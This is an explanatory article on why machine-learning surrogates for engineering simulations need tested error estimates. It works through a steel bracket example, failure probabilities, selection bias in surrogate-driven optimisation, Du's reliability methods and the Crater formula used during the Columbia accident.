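# Uncertainty estimates as a condition for trusting machine-learning surrogates in engineering

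## What a learned surrogate is and where its errors come from

A surrogate is a fast model that engineers fit to the results of a slower simulation, or of physical tests, and then use in their place. Some surrogates are simple polynomials, and others are neural networks with millions of adjustable parameters. They produce approximate results in milliseconds, while the original simulation may take hours or days. Standards bodies, regulators and many researchers hold that a safety decision should not rely on such a result without a tested estimate of its error.

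In structural engineering, the slow simulation, or high-fidelity solver, is usually a finite-element code. The engineer divides a part into many small elements and specifies the material, the supports and the loads. The code assembles the elements into one large system of equations, solves it for the displacements, and then computes the stresses and strains. *Systematic Mapping of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Finite-Element-Based Structural Engineering* (2026) identifies the solving step as the bottleneck once the number of elements grows, and repeated analyses make it worse.

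### From solver runs to a fitted function

Suppose a steel bracket is bolted to a wall and carries a load through a pin in a hole. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The engineer wants to know the peak stress to compare it with the strength of the steel. Peak stress is the quantity of interest, meaning the output the decision is based on. It depends on the plate thickness $t$, the load $F$ and the hole radius $r$, and one solver run gives the peak stress $s$ for one combination of the three.

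Design studies need far more than one solver run. Ten thicknesses, ten loads and ten radii make 1,000 combinations, which take about two weeks to compute at twenty minutes a run. Questions about probability need even more runs. For example, an engineer may want to know how often the peak stress will exceed the limit if the plate thickness varies a little from batch to batch and the load varies a lot in service. The direct method is to draw a random thickness, load and radius, run the solver, and repeat. According to *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues, 2026), reliable statistics of this kind typically take thousands to millions of samples, and a million runs of a one-minute finite-element model would take a computer roughly two years.

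The usual remedy has three steps. The engineer runs the solver on a manageable set of combinations, say 200. Then comes the choice of a function $\hat f(t, F, r; \theta)$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and a search for the parameter values that bring it closest to the solver's results, most simply by least squares:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{n=1}^{200} \left( s^{(n)} - \hat f(t^{(n)}, F^{(n)}, r^{(n)}; \theta) \right)^2$$

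Machine-learning researchers call this search training. The fit uses only those 200 rows of numbers unless the engineer builds in some physics. The fitted function then replaces the solver, and a million evaluations at a millisecond each take about 17 minutes.

Surveys differ on how widely industry uses surrogates. SimScale's *The State of Engineering AI 2026* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations deployed them in 2025, based on a survey of 350 senior engineering leaders, though 84% described the deployment as limited and only 8% as extensive. SimScale sells simulation software, and every respondent came from a firm with more than 1,000 employees. *Engineering Technology Outlook 2026* (Albright, 2025), by contrast, found that 33% of 194 trade magazine readers were using AI or machine learning of any kind. Both figures can be right if most large firms have a pilot project but few engineers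 use surrogates themselves.

### Two gaps that one test score cannot cover

Suppose the surrogate predicts a peak stress of 240 MPa for a particular bracket, and a check run of the solver also gives 240. The engineer then builds the bracket, glues strain gauges around the hole, and infers 285. The solver's model had spread the load evenly over the inside of the hole, while the real pin bears on one edge. The total error splits into two parts:

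$$s_{\text{real}} - \hat s = (s_{\text{real}} - s_{\text{solver}}) + (s_{\text{solver}} - \hat s)$$

Here the second bracketed term is zero and the first is 45 MPa. Ten thousand more check runs would not have revealed the 45 MPa error, because they all contain the same assumption about the pin. A surrogate that matches the solver perfectly also reproduces the solver's mistakes.

*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) distinguishes model discrepancy, the mismatch between simulator and target, from surrogate approximation error, the mismatch between surrogate and simulator. Taylor, Louis and Mocko (2025), in *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation*, state as an axiom that a surrogate always has lower fidelity than the model that generated its training data. This is too strong as a claim about single predictions. A surrogate that by luck overshot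 the solver by 20 MPa would land nearer to the measured 285 MPa, though nobody could tell without the measurement. But their argument is about information, and it seems right that sampling a solver cannot add knowledge of the world that the solver lacks.

Published error figures often measure only the gap between the surrogate and the solver. *Uncertainty Quantification in Coupled Multiphysics Systems via Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2026) deals with the bowing of nuclear fuel assemblies, the tall bundles of fuel rods in a reactor core. For a row of 15 assemblies, the surrogates introduced an uncertainty of at most 0.26 mm, on displacements of about 10 mm. This small uncertainty supports using the surrogates in place of the solver in such simulations, but it does not measure how closely the solver's results match the bowing of real assemblies.

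### Six sources of error

Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, list four sources of error that learned models share with conventional simulation, and two more that come with learning from data. In the bracket they look like this:

| Source | In the bracket | Gap it widens |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | The elements at the edge of the hole are too coarse to capture the top of the stress peak | Solver to reality |
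| Uncertain inputs | Nobody knows the exact load in service | Solver to reality |
| Uncertain parameters | The stiffness of the steel comes from a handful of tests | Solver to reality |
| Wrong model form | The solver spreads the pin load evenly; or the surrogate is a quadratic and the true curve is not | Either |
| Too few training runs (sampling error) | No run combines a thin plate with a large hole | Surrogate to solver |
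| Imperfect optimisation | Training stops at parameter values that fit worse than the best available | Surrogate to solver |

The first four are familiar to conventional analysts and can be large. Taylor and colleagues cite a fluid-flow study in which the spacing of the computational grid was the largest source of uncertainty.

Sampling error is easiest to bound when an engineer varies only the hole radius and draws a straight line between two neighbouring runs. If the runs are a distance $h$ apart, the line misses the solver's curve by at most $Mh^2/8$, where $M$ measures how sharply the curve bends. This is the simplest case of a bound that Taylor and colleagues quote for polynomials. Halving the spacing divides the bound by four, but with three inputs on a regular grid it also multiplies the number of runs by about eight. The engineer also doesn't know $M$ before running the solver across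 the region. Neural networks generally have no comparable formula, as Jakeman and colleagues note, so their users have to measure the error on runs held back from training.

Only the more flexible surrogates have optimisation error. Least squares finds the best coefficients of a polynomial to machine precision. A neural network's training objective has many local minima, so the result depends on the starting point and on the random order of the data. *Architecture-Aware Mixed Precision for Replica-Exchange Training of Geometry-Aware Neural Operators* (Jeon, Penwarden and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the size of the effect on 6,315 finite-element cases for 2,105 jet-engine brackets, each under up to three loadings. With a training method that runs two coupled copies of the network, one of them noisier so that it explores more widely, the error in the predicted stress field averaged about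 28% of the field's overall magnitude. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, it was about 55%. The study was designed to compare ways of saving memory, not to rank training methods, so the contrast is only an illustration. Both figures describe the whole field, and the error in the peak stress could be smaller or larger.

Some surrogates, such as Gaussian processes, produce an error bar with each prediction, meaning any stated estimate of how far the prediction may be from the true value. Jakeman and colleagues warn that such an error bar typically covers only one of the sources of error on their list.

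### Uncertainty from ignorance and uncertainty from variation

Engineers sort these sources into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty is real variation in loads, materials or dimensions, which more data cannot reduce. For the bracket, variation in plate thickness from the mill is aleatory. Uncertainty about what the solver would return for a thin plate with a large hole is epistemic, and one more run would resolve it. Engineers can use this distinction to decide where to spend money. Further runs or tests address epistemic uncertainty, while a thicker plate or a tighter tolerance addresses aleatory uncertainty.

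Surrogate error is epistemic. *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates* (2025) traces it to limited training data, incomplete model structure and simplifying assumptions. It can be mistaken for noise because the surrogate's errors over the 200 training runs scatter around zero, much as measurement errors do. But most solvers in mechanics are deterministic, so the same thickness, load and radius give the same peak stress every time.

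The scatter arises because the surrogate cannot follow every feature of the solver's output. Say the peak stress climbs steeply once the hole comes close to the edge of the plate, and the surrogate is a quadratic. The quadratic will run above the solver's values in some places and below them in others. Further runs pin down its coefficients ever more firmly and leave those misses where they are. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, a study of surrogates for computer-aided engineering, write the predicted variance of one of their methods as a sum:

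$$\sigma^2_{\text{pred}}(x) = \sigma^2_{\text{epi}}(x) + \sigma^2_{\text{res}}(x)$$

The term $\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}$ reflects how weakly the training data constrain the prediction at input $x$, and it may shrink as relevant runs are added. The residual term $\sigma^2_{\text{res}}$ reflects the typical size of the remaining errors. With measured data, it could represent randomness. Deterministic simulations have no randomness, and Tangsali and colleagues interpret the term as a discrepancy between the surrogate and the solver. A more flexible function might remove most of this discrepancy, but an analyst who mistook it for aleatory scatter would conclude that it could not be reduced.

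A missing input has the same effect. If the brackets also differ in the rounding of an inner corner and the surrogate never receives that dimension, two brackets with the same $t$, $F$ and $r$ can have different stresses. The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is unclear here. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) lists a reduction in the number of inputs as an aleatory cause and missing input features as an epistemic one. The classification depends largely on whether anyone could go back and record the missing dimension.

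### Intervals, coverage and the range of use

An error bar is often a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. For example, Nemani and colleagues describe a model that predicts a bearing's remaining life as 120 ± 15 weeks at 95%. They call this a confidence interval, though statisticians usually keep that term for a range around an unknown constant, such as an average. If the errors follow a bell curve, 15 weeks is 1.96 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is about 7.7 weeks.

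Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the interval. To measure it for the bracket, the engineer holds back 200 solver runs from training, uses the surrogate to compute a 95% interval for each, and counts how many intervals contain the solver's value. If 190 do, coverage is 95%, which matches the stated level. If 150 do, coverage is 75% and the intervals are too narrow. This count treats the solver's result as the true value. All 200 runs assume an even pin load, so intervals with 95% coverage on those runs can still miss every strain-gauge reading.

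Coverage also depends on which cases are counted. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was fitted on and the cases it is used on. A surrogate trained on hole radii from 3 to 8 mm faces this shift at 12 mm, but also within that range if the training brackets were all thick and the new one is thin. Learned models usually do worse when they extrapolate, and a test set drawn from the same pool as the training data will not show this. Jeon and colleagues, for example, split their jet-engine bracket data by combinations of shape and loading, so 1,004 of the 1,022 shapes in the test set also appeared in training under another load. They state that their scores measure performance on new cases and loadings, not on new shapes, but a designer with a new bracket needs the score for new shapes.

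The validation domain is the range of inputs over which a model has been shown to agree with measurements or another accepted reference. Taylor and colleagues explain the need for one with the approximation $\sin x \approx x$. Its accuracy can only be stated for a given range, since the error is below 1% up to about 14 degrees but 57% at 90 degrees. A surrogate's validation domain can be much smaller than the range of its training runs. For example, the solver may have covered every radius from 3 to 8 mm while the laboratory tested only two brackets, both at 5 mm.

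Verification checks whether the code solves its equations correctly, and validation checks whether those are the right equations for the intended use. Jakeman and colleagues observe that data grow scarcer as the work moves from idealised test problems to the real application, and that engineers build models largely to predict what they cannot test. Some use beyond the validation domain is therefore normal, and engineers have to estimate the error there without measurements to check their estimate against.

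### Two meanings of calibration

In statistics and machine learning, error bars are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. In simulation standards, calibration means adjusting a model's physical parameters until its output fits experimental data. "Tuning" is a clearer word for this. Jakeman and colleagues also distinguish tuning from training, which sets a network's weights using simulation data. Tuning comes afterward and searches for the inputs at which the trained network matches observations of a real system.

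The same bracket could go through all three. Training fits the network to the 200 solver runs. Tuning might lower the assumed stiffness of the steel until the predicted strains agree with the gauges. Calibrating the error bars might widen every interval by a third because too many held-back runs fell outside. None of these steps can replace another, and tuning can do harm if the analyst mistakes it for evidence of accuracy. If the error is actually in the pin load, a lower stiffness may make the predicted strains match the gauges for the wrong reason, and the fit will fail on a bracket with a different hole. Ranftl and colleagues recommend adding an explicit discrepancy term between solver and experiment, so that errors in the model's structure do not end up in its material parameters. They also acknowledge that the data are often not enough to separate structural errors from errors in the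 parameters.

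## Why a single predicted number cannot settle a safety decision

The case for demanding an error estimate from a surrogate rests on three premises:

1. A safety decision compares the demand on a part with its capacity to carry that demand.
2. Whether the margin between the two is wide enough depends on its size relative to the total uncertainty.
3. A point prediction, meaning one number with no error bar, leaves out part of that uncertainty.

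If all three premises hold, a point prediction does not contain enough information for the decision. Few engineers would dispute them in this general form, but finding out how much the missing information matters takes a calculation.

### The limit-state calculation

A limit state is the boundary between safe and failed. Engineers usually write it as capacity minus demand equal to zero:

$$g = R - S = 0$$

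For the bracket, the capacity $R$ is the allowable stress, 300 MPa, and the demand $S$ is the peak stress, which the surrogate predicts to be 250 MPa. These numbers are also invented, and the example treats 300 as exact, although real allowables come from scattered test results. A negative $g$ counts as failure here, even if the bracket does not break.

The margin is 50 MPa. Suppose thickness and load vary enough between brackets to give the peak stress a bell-curve spread with a standard deviation of 15 MPa. The margin is then 3.33 standard deviations, and the failure probability is

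$$P_f = \Phi\left(-\frac{50}{15}\right) = \Phi(-3.33) \approx 0.0004$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

This assumes that 250 MPa is exactly right for the average bracket. Suppose instead that the surrogate has an error of its own, also bell-shaped, centred on zero and independent of the input variation, with a standard deviation of 20 MPa. The variances of independent quantities add, so the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{15^2 + 20^2} = 25$ MPa, and

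$$P_f = \Phi\left(-\frac{50}{25}\right) = \Phi(-2) \approx 0.023$$

That is about fifty times higher, for the same bracket and the same prediction. With a target of one failure in a thousand, the bracket would pass easily under the first calculation and fail by a wide margin under the second.

The effect depends strongly on the size of the surrogate error:

| Surrogate error (standard deviation, MPa) | Total standard deviation (MPa) | Failure probability at a predicted 250 MPa | Predicted stress needed to keep the probability at 0.0004 (MPa) |
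|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 0.0004 | 250 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 0.0008 | 247 |
| 10 | 18.0 | 0.003 | 240 |
| 20 | 25.0 | 0.023 | 217 |
| 30 | 33.5 | 0.068 | 188 |

An error of 5 MPa requires almost no extra margin, because variation in the inputs affects the stress much more. With an error of 20 MPa, the engineer has to lower the predicted stress by another 33 MPa to be as safe as before, which probably means a thicker plate. So the surrogate doesn't have to be perfect, but the engineer needs to know roughly how large its error is.

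Even when the margin is large, approving a part relies on an estimate of the surrogate's error. If the surrogate predicted 60 MPa against an allowable of 300 MPa, most engineers would approve the bracket without asking for an error bar. They would be assuming that the prediction is not too low by more than 240 MPa, which is a crude error estimate.

### What an average test error leaves out

The limit-state calculation requires the surrogate's error for this particular design at stresses near 300 MPa. The surrogate's average error on held-back solver runs, which a developer could cite, is weak evidence of that error.

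In a random sample of 200 production brackets, fewer than one on average would have a peak stress above 290 MPa. If the surrogate is off by 2 MPa on 199 of them and by 40 MPa on the one near the limit, its average error is 2.2 MPa, and a reader could not tell from that average that one error was 40 MPa. A smaller error near the limit can also matter. If the surrogate predicts stresses just 5 MPa too low there, the true failure probability is 0.00135, about three times the calculated one.

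*Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) illustrates the problem on a wavy test function with four separate failure regions. The surrogate's predictions in those regions are reasonably accurate, but they lie so close to the failure threshold that small errors put some inputs on the wrong side of it. A failure probability computed by sampling the surrogate then misclassifies those inputs. Sudret (2012) likewise warns in the review *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* that nothing in principle guarantees that the surrogate's failure probability is close to the true one.

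*Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement* (Li and Stinis, 2015) makes a stronger claim, citing an earlier proof that sampling a surrogate can give a wrong failure probability however small the surrogate's average error. In an extreme case where every bracket had a true margin of 0.1 MPa, an error of 0.2 MPa could raise the estimated failure probability from 0 to 1. Although a small average error doesn't guarantee an accurate probability, a better surrogate will normally give a better estimate in a problem like the bracket, where stresses spread smoothly.

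Still, the guarantee is remarkably weak. Li and Stinis consider a hybrid method that trusts the surrogate except in a band around the limit state, where the engineer runs the true model instead. To keep the error in the failure probability below $\varepsilon$, the half-width $\gamma$ of that band must satisfy

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\epsilon_p}{\varepsilon^{1/p}}$$

where $\epsilon_p$ is the surrogate's error averaged in a way that depends on $p$. With $p = 2$ it is the familiar root-mean-square error. If that is 2 MPa and the engineer wants the probability to within 0.0001, the band reaches 200 MPa on either side of the limit, which takes in practically every bracket. A guaranteed maximum error of 2 MPa, by contrast, would need a band of only 2 MPa. Most of what a safety calculation needs is therefore in the worst errors near the boundary, and those are what averaging removes.

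The reported average error may also be for something other than the quantity of interest. *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* (2026) makes this point about a surrogate for the flow around very fast vehicles. A small average error over the whole flow field shows that the surrogate reproduces the flow, but designers use a few numbers computed from the field, and computing them can amplify the error or cancel it. The study checks four such numbers on 37 shapes and bases its quantitative conclusions on drag and mean heating. For peak heating, it recommends confirming the ranking of similar designs with the solver. Safety often depends on peak values, such as the stress at the bracket's hole.

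### Why the best-looking design flatters the surrogate

So far the bracket has been one fixed design, but engineers often use a surrogate to compare thousands of designs and keep the best. This selection creates a bias even if the surrogate's errors average zero.

Each predicted stress is the true stress plus an error. An engineer who keeps the design with the lowest predicted stress is selecting partly for low true stress and partly for an error that lowers the prediction. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest case, quoted in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are equally good and each estimate has an independent normal error. The best estimate is then too favourable by 0.85 standard deviations on average.

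The bias grows with the number of candidate designs. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) explains that for $N$ equally good designs, the bias equals the standard deviation of the error times the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. That expected maximum is about 1.5 for 10 designs, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

Suppose an engineer uses the surrogate with the 20 MPa error to screen 100 bracket designs that all have a true peak stress of 290 MPa, and picks the one with the lowest prediction. That prediction will be around 240 MPa. Including the surrogate error gives a margin of 60 MPa, a total standard deviation of 25 MPa, and a failure probability of 0.008. The real probability is $\Phi(-10/15)$, or about 0.25. The estimate is about thirty times too low because the error bar was correct for a design picked at random, but the engineer picked this one for its low prediction.

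The expected disappointment is greatest when the designs are equally good. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm, in a correction to their published figures, that it shrinks as the true values move apart. If the true stresses in the example also had a standard deviation of 20 MPa, the expected disappointment would be about 35 MPa instead of 50. Prediction errors also tend to be similar for similar designs, so a hundred near-copies have the effect of fewer than a hundred independent draws.

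But searches also tend to move towards unusual designs, where the surrogate has little data and larger errors. Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries*, measured this shift for 3,405 wing sections taken from optimisation runs. (CFD, or computational fluid dynamics, is the high-fidelity solver for flow problems.) They measured each shape's distance to its nearest neighbours in the training set and chose a threshold that only 1% of the training shapes exceeded. They found that 99.6% of the sections from optimisation exceeded it. In a Mars drone task far outside the training data, the surrogate predicted a physically impossible negative drag coefficient for one candidate.

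Optimisation also tends to leave designs right on a constraint, where a tiny error can change whether they pass. For one candidate that Lei and colleagues examined, the pitching-moment coefficient, which describes how strongly the air twists the wing nose-down, could be no lower than −0.092. The surrogate predicted a passing value of −0.09181, but CFD gave −0.09226, which fails. The surrogate was off by only about half a percent, which would normally be an excellent test score.

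Predicted gains can shrink considerably when checked by simulation. In *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026), researchers used several methods to alter car shapes until a surrogate predicted 30% less drag, then simulated 20 cars per method. The simulated reductions averaged between about 14% and 21%, depending on the method. Selection bias explains only part of the gap, because the surrogate predicted only pressure drag, while the simulation also included skin friction.

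*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test, on aircraft wings with 38 adjustable dimensions. One method made 4,096 evaluations with the surrogate, then ran CFD on the 32 wings it ranked highest. The share of those runs that returned a valid score was 0% at low lift, 26% at medium lift and 37% at high lift. In the rest, the software could not build a usable grid around the wing or the flow calculation did not finish properly, which doesn't prove that the wings were physically impossible. But the surrogate, trained only on successful simulations, returned a confident-looking number for every one of these wings.

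The size of the bias varies too much for a standard correction. In one WingBench run, the surrogate stayed within 0.5% of CFD on three successive designs, while predictions from an extra model, fitted by an AI agent during the run, were about 12% too optimistic. Good test scores do not rule out the bias either. In *ShapeBench*, Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026) saw searches drift to low-confidence extremes of the design space even with well-trained and rigorously validated surrogates. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which a straight-line model has a very small mean squared error, yet the option it ranks highest is worth nothing, because the model is badly wrong only at the very end of the range, where its maximum lies.

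An uncertainty signal can at least expose such cases. In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026), removing a constraint on the surrogate's confidence made the predicted cost of the final design 17% lower, but the confidence score dropped to nearly zero. Anyone who looked only at the predicted cost would have preferred that design. Running the solver on the final design would also catch many of these errors.

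### How Du and co-workers include the surrogate's error

Xiaoping Du, a mechanical engineer at Purdue University, has developed several ways of carrying surrogate error through a reliability calculation. They share one device. With $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ for the mean and standard deviation that a Gaussian process surrogate predicts at input $x$, Du writes the response as

$$Y = \mu(X) + U\,\sigma(X)$$

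where $X$ stands for the varying inputs and $U$ is an independent standard normal variable. The surrogate's error becomes one more random input next to thickness and load, and existing reliability methods can then handle it.

Du (2024), in *Accounting for Machine Learning Prediction Errors in Design*, combines this with the most probable point, a standard tool for estimating small failure probabilities. The analyst rescales every random input to a standard normal variable and finds the point on the limit state nearest the origin. The failure probability is approximately $\Phi(-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the distance from the origin to that point. For the bracket, $\beta$ is 2. At the nearest point, the inputs raise the stress by 18 MPa and the surrogate underestimates it by 32 MPa, so the most likely way for the bracket to exceed its allowable stress is mostly surrogate error. Du demonstrated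 the method on a shaft and a beam.

The later *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning-Based Prediction* (Du, 2025) uses polynomial chaos, which approximates the response by a weighted sum of special polynomials in the random inputs. The weights directly give the mean, the variance and each input's share of the variance, including that of $U$. The method was tested on the safety margin of a gearbox shaft and the temperature at the edge of a heated copper plate. Means and standard deviations were within 1.3% of those from 100,000 random samples, even in a variant that evaluated the surrogate only 13 times. Surrogate error accounted for about 12% of the variance for the shaft with 100 training runs, and 11% for the plate with 200. For the shaft, it was substantial with 30 training runs and negligible with 500.

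An engineer can use a breakdown like this to decide whether to buy more solver runs or tighter tolerances. But Du takes the surrogate's error bars as given and draws the random samples from the same surrogate, so the close agreement checks only the arithmetic. In the shaft example, the margin is yield strength minus stress, and the listed standard deviation of the strength alone is 30 MPa. With independent inputs, the margin's standard deviation must be at least 30 MPa, but the reported figure is about 23 MPa. Either the table of inputs contains a misprint or the surrogate responds too weakly to strength, and sampling the same surrogate cannot show which.

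In *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates*, Tootchi and Du address a weakness of the most-probable-point search. Near a training run, $\sigma(x)$ is almost zero, so only a very large $U$ reaches the limit state. This creates sharp peaks in the boundary that can mislead the search. They therefore leave $U$ out of the search, fix it at a few values, compute an ordinary failure probability at each, and take a weighted average. The values and weights come from Gauss-Hermite quadrature, a standard rule for averaging over a normal variable.

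With three points, the values are −1.73, 0 and 1.73, and the weights are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The bracket's failure probabilities at those values are about 0.00000001, 0.0004 and 0.153, and their weighted average is 0.026, against an exact 0.023. Tootchi and Du suggest 5 to 20 points. Their tests gave these results, where the last column is the standard deviation of the failure probability across values of $U$, divided by its mean:

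| Test problem | Training runs | Failure probability, true model | Failure probability, surrogate with its error bars | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-variable formula | 3, far from the limit state | 0.0040 | 0.00085 | 1.0 |
| Same formula | More, one of them nearer the limit state | 0.0040 | 0.0051 | 0.12 |
| Gearbox shaft | 200 | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | 0.3 |
| Deflection of a bracket | 10 | Not computed, because of cost | 0.0015 | 3.9 |

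Tootchi and Du emphasise that quadrature is more accurate than the older search. In the first row, quadrature came within 1.3% of the random-sampling result of 0.00085, while the search was 28% off. But the true value is almost five times higher than the sampling result. Including the surrogate's error bars did not correct the estimate, because the surrogate was poor, having been trained on three distant runs, and its error bars did not make up for that.

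The relative spread of 1.0 in that row was a warning. In the second row, the spread was too small, suggesting an uncertainty of about 12% when the actual error was 28%. For the bracket, a spread nearly four times the mean suggests that ten solver runs were far too few, and nobody can tell how far 0.0015 is from the true value without a reference calculation. The reliability of these methods therefore depends on the accuracy of the error bars they use.

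### One averaged probability or a range

The 0.023 for the bracket is an average over the surrogate's possible errors. Whether engineers should average this way is disputed, because thickness varies between brackets, while the surrogate's error is much the same for every bracket made to one drawing.

If the factory makes 1,000 brackets, an average failure probability of 0.023 means an expected 23 failures, but 23 is not a typical outcome. If the surrogate is exactly right, the failure probability is 0.0004 and probably no bracket exceeds the allowable. If the surrogate is 39 MPa too low, the edge of its 95% range, about 240 brackets exceed it. At the opposite edge, the failure probability is about one in a billion. The average is well above the 0.0004 in the middle of this range because a minority of cases with high failure probabilities accounts for most of it.

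Engineers who separate the two kinds of uncertainty would report the range. It shows that the failures would happen together and that the problem is ignorance, which one more solver run might remove. The average shows neither, since a failure probability of 0.023 that came entirely from variation in the steel would look the same but call for a different response.

The case for averaging is that someone has to approve or reject the bracket. A range from one in a billion to one in four does not settle that decision, and designing for the worst end can make almost any part too heavy. Tootchi and Du note that early methods, which put worst-case bounds on epistemic uncertainty, often gave overly conservative designs, and that probabilistic treatments developed partly in response. Averaging also gives the correct expected number of failures if the assumed distribution of the surrogate's error is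 right. That is a large assumption, since the standard deviation of 20 MPa is itself an estimate. But the ends of a range depend on the same estimate, and also on an arbitrary choice of 95%.

The average seems the better basis for a decision when each failure is about equally bad. It is a poor basis when a hundred failures together are much worse than a hundred separate ones, for example when a whole fleet shares the part, and it does not help in deciding whether to gather more data. Quadrature makes the choice less pressing because it computes the separate probabilities first, then gives both their mean and their spread with almost no extra computation.

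### The objection that safety factors already cover model error

Practising engineers may think it excessive to account separately for a surrogate error of 20 MPa, since safety factors already exist partly to cover imperfect calculations. If the steel yields at 450 MPa and a safety factor of 1.5 sets the allowable stress at 300 MPa, a bracket stressed 10 MPa above the allowable is still 140 MPa short of yielding.

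For an error of that size, the objection is largely right. But the 150 MPa between the allowable and the yield strength also has to cover overloads, poor batches of steel, corrosion, bad workmanship and simplifications in the solver, such as the evenly spread pin load. Suppose together these have a standard deviation of 50 MPa. A bracket with a predicted stress of 250 MPa is then four standard deviations from yielding, so its probability of yielding is about 0.00003. Adding a surrogate error of 20 MPa raises this to 0.0001, which many engineers would accept. If the surrogate error is 60 MPa, the probability rises to 0.005, more than 150 times the original figure.

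A safety factor covers the errors of some surrogates but not others, and an engineer cannot tell which without an estimate of the error. A factor of 1.5 that has worked for decades has done so with a particular kind of analysis, usually run by people who knew its typical errors. It may not work for a surrogate whose errors are unknown. Errors can differ greatly even between surrogates built from the same data, as with the two training methods that Jeon and colleagues used on jet-engine brackets. Engineers also used to compare far fewer designs. A factor that was adequate when an engineer analysed five candidates may not be adequate when a program screens 4,000 and keeps the one whose performance the surrogate most overestimates.

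A fixed safety factor can also be wasteful where a surrogate is very accurate. Tootchi and Du propose using larger factors or wider margins where the relative spread of the failure probability is high, and less conservative ones where it is low. The size of the factor then depends on the error estimate that a fixed factor was supposed to replace.

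## Failures of approximate models whose error was unknown

Engineers used approximate models long before machine learning, and accident investigations record how some of them failed. One of these models contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. About 82 seconds after Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a block of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. During re-entry on 1 February, superheated air entered the wing through the damaged area and melted its aluminium structure. The shuttle broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, killing all seven crew members.

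While the space shuttle Columbia was still in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a formula called Crater (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, *Report Volume I*, 2003). Crater was not machine learning, but like a surrogate, it gave a quick answer in place of new impact tests or a slow simulation. Finite-element codes could handle a wider range of projectiles, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them for this purpose because of the time needed to check their results against tests.

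### A formula fitted to small projectiles

Engineers wrote the original equation in 1966 for tiny meteoroids hitting the Apollo spacecraft. Between 1979 and 1985 they adapted it to the tiles on the shuttle's underside. It predicts the depth $p$ to which a piece of debris penetrates a tile:

$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\; d\; \rho_P^{0.27}\,(V - V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

Here $L$, $d$ and $\rho_P$ are the projectile's length, diameter and density. $V$ is its speed perpendicular to the tile, and $V^*$ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. $S_T$ and $\rho_T$ are the tile's compressive strength and density. The constant 0.0195 is empirical.

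The Board compared Crater's limits with the values for Columbia's flight:

| Quantity | Limits for Crater | Foam that struck Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | Up to 810 | About 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |
| Volume in tests (cubic inches) | Up to 3 | About 1,200 |

Only the foam's diameter and volume were outside the limits, both by a wide margin. The foam had 400 times the volume of the largest test projectile, and during the flight engineers thought it might have 640 times. Even the stated range for diameter seems to go beyond the tests, since a cylinder two inches across and two inches long already has a volume of about 6 cubic inches.

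In Crater's formula, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter $d$ if the length-to-diameter ratio $L/d$, the speed and the materials stay fixed. The largest test block measured 3 by 1 by 1 inches, which gave it a ratio close to the foam's. At the same speed and density, Crater therefore predicts that the foam will go about 6.3 times as deep as the test block. Almost all of that factor comes from the assumed proportionality, which nobody had tested at such a size.

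If depth actually grew as $d^{1.2}$, the foam would go 43% deeper than Crater predicts, and if it grew as $d^{0.8}$, 30% less deep. The same rule may not hold at every size, because a tile's coating and dense lower layer do not get thicker when the projectile gets bigger. The tests also used single tiles rather than groups of tiles as installed on the shuttle.

### How engineers discounted the warning

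The Boeing engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam, but he did not consult the more experienced analysts at another Boeing site. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium airframe to the heat of re-entry.

The Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers, discounted this result for two reasons. In the tests with small projectiles, Crater had predicted more damage than occurred, so engineers considered it conservative. Crater also left out the tile's dense lower layer, which is much stronger than the fragile material above. The team concluded that the foam would not get through that layer.

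Both facts were true, but neither supports the conclusion on its own. Crater had been observed to overpredict only for projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, and it could have underpredicted at 1,200. The dense layer would have resisted the foam, but the Board found that the team had no theoretical or experimental validation for assuming that the layer would stop it.

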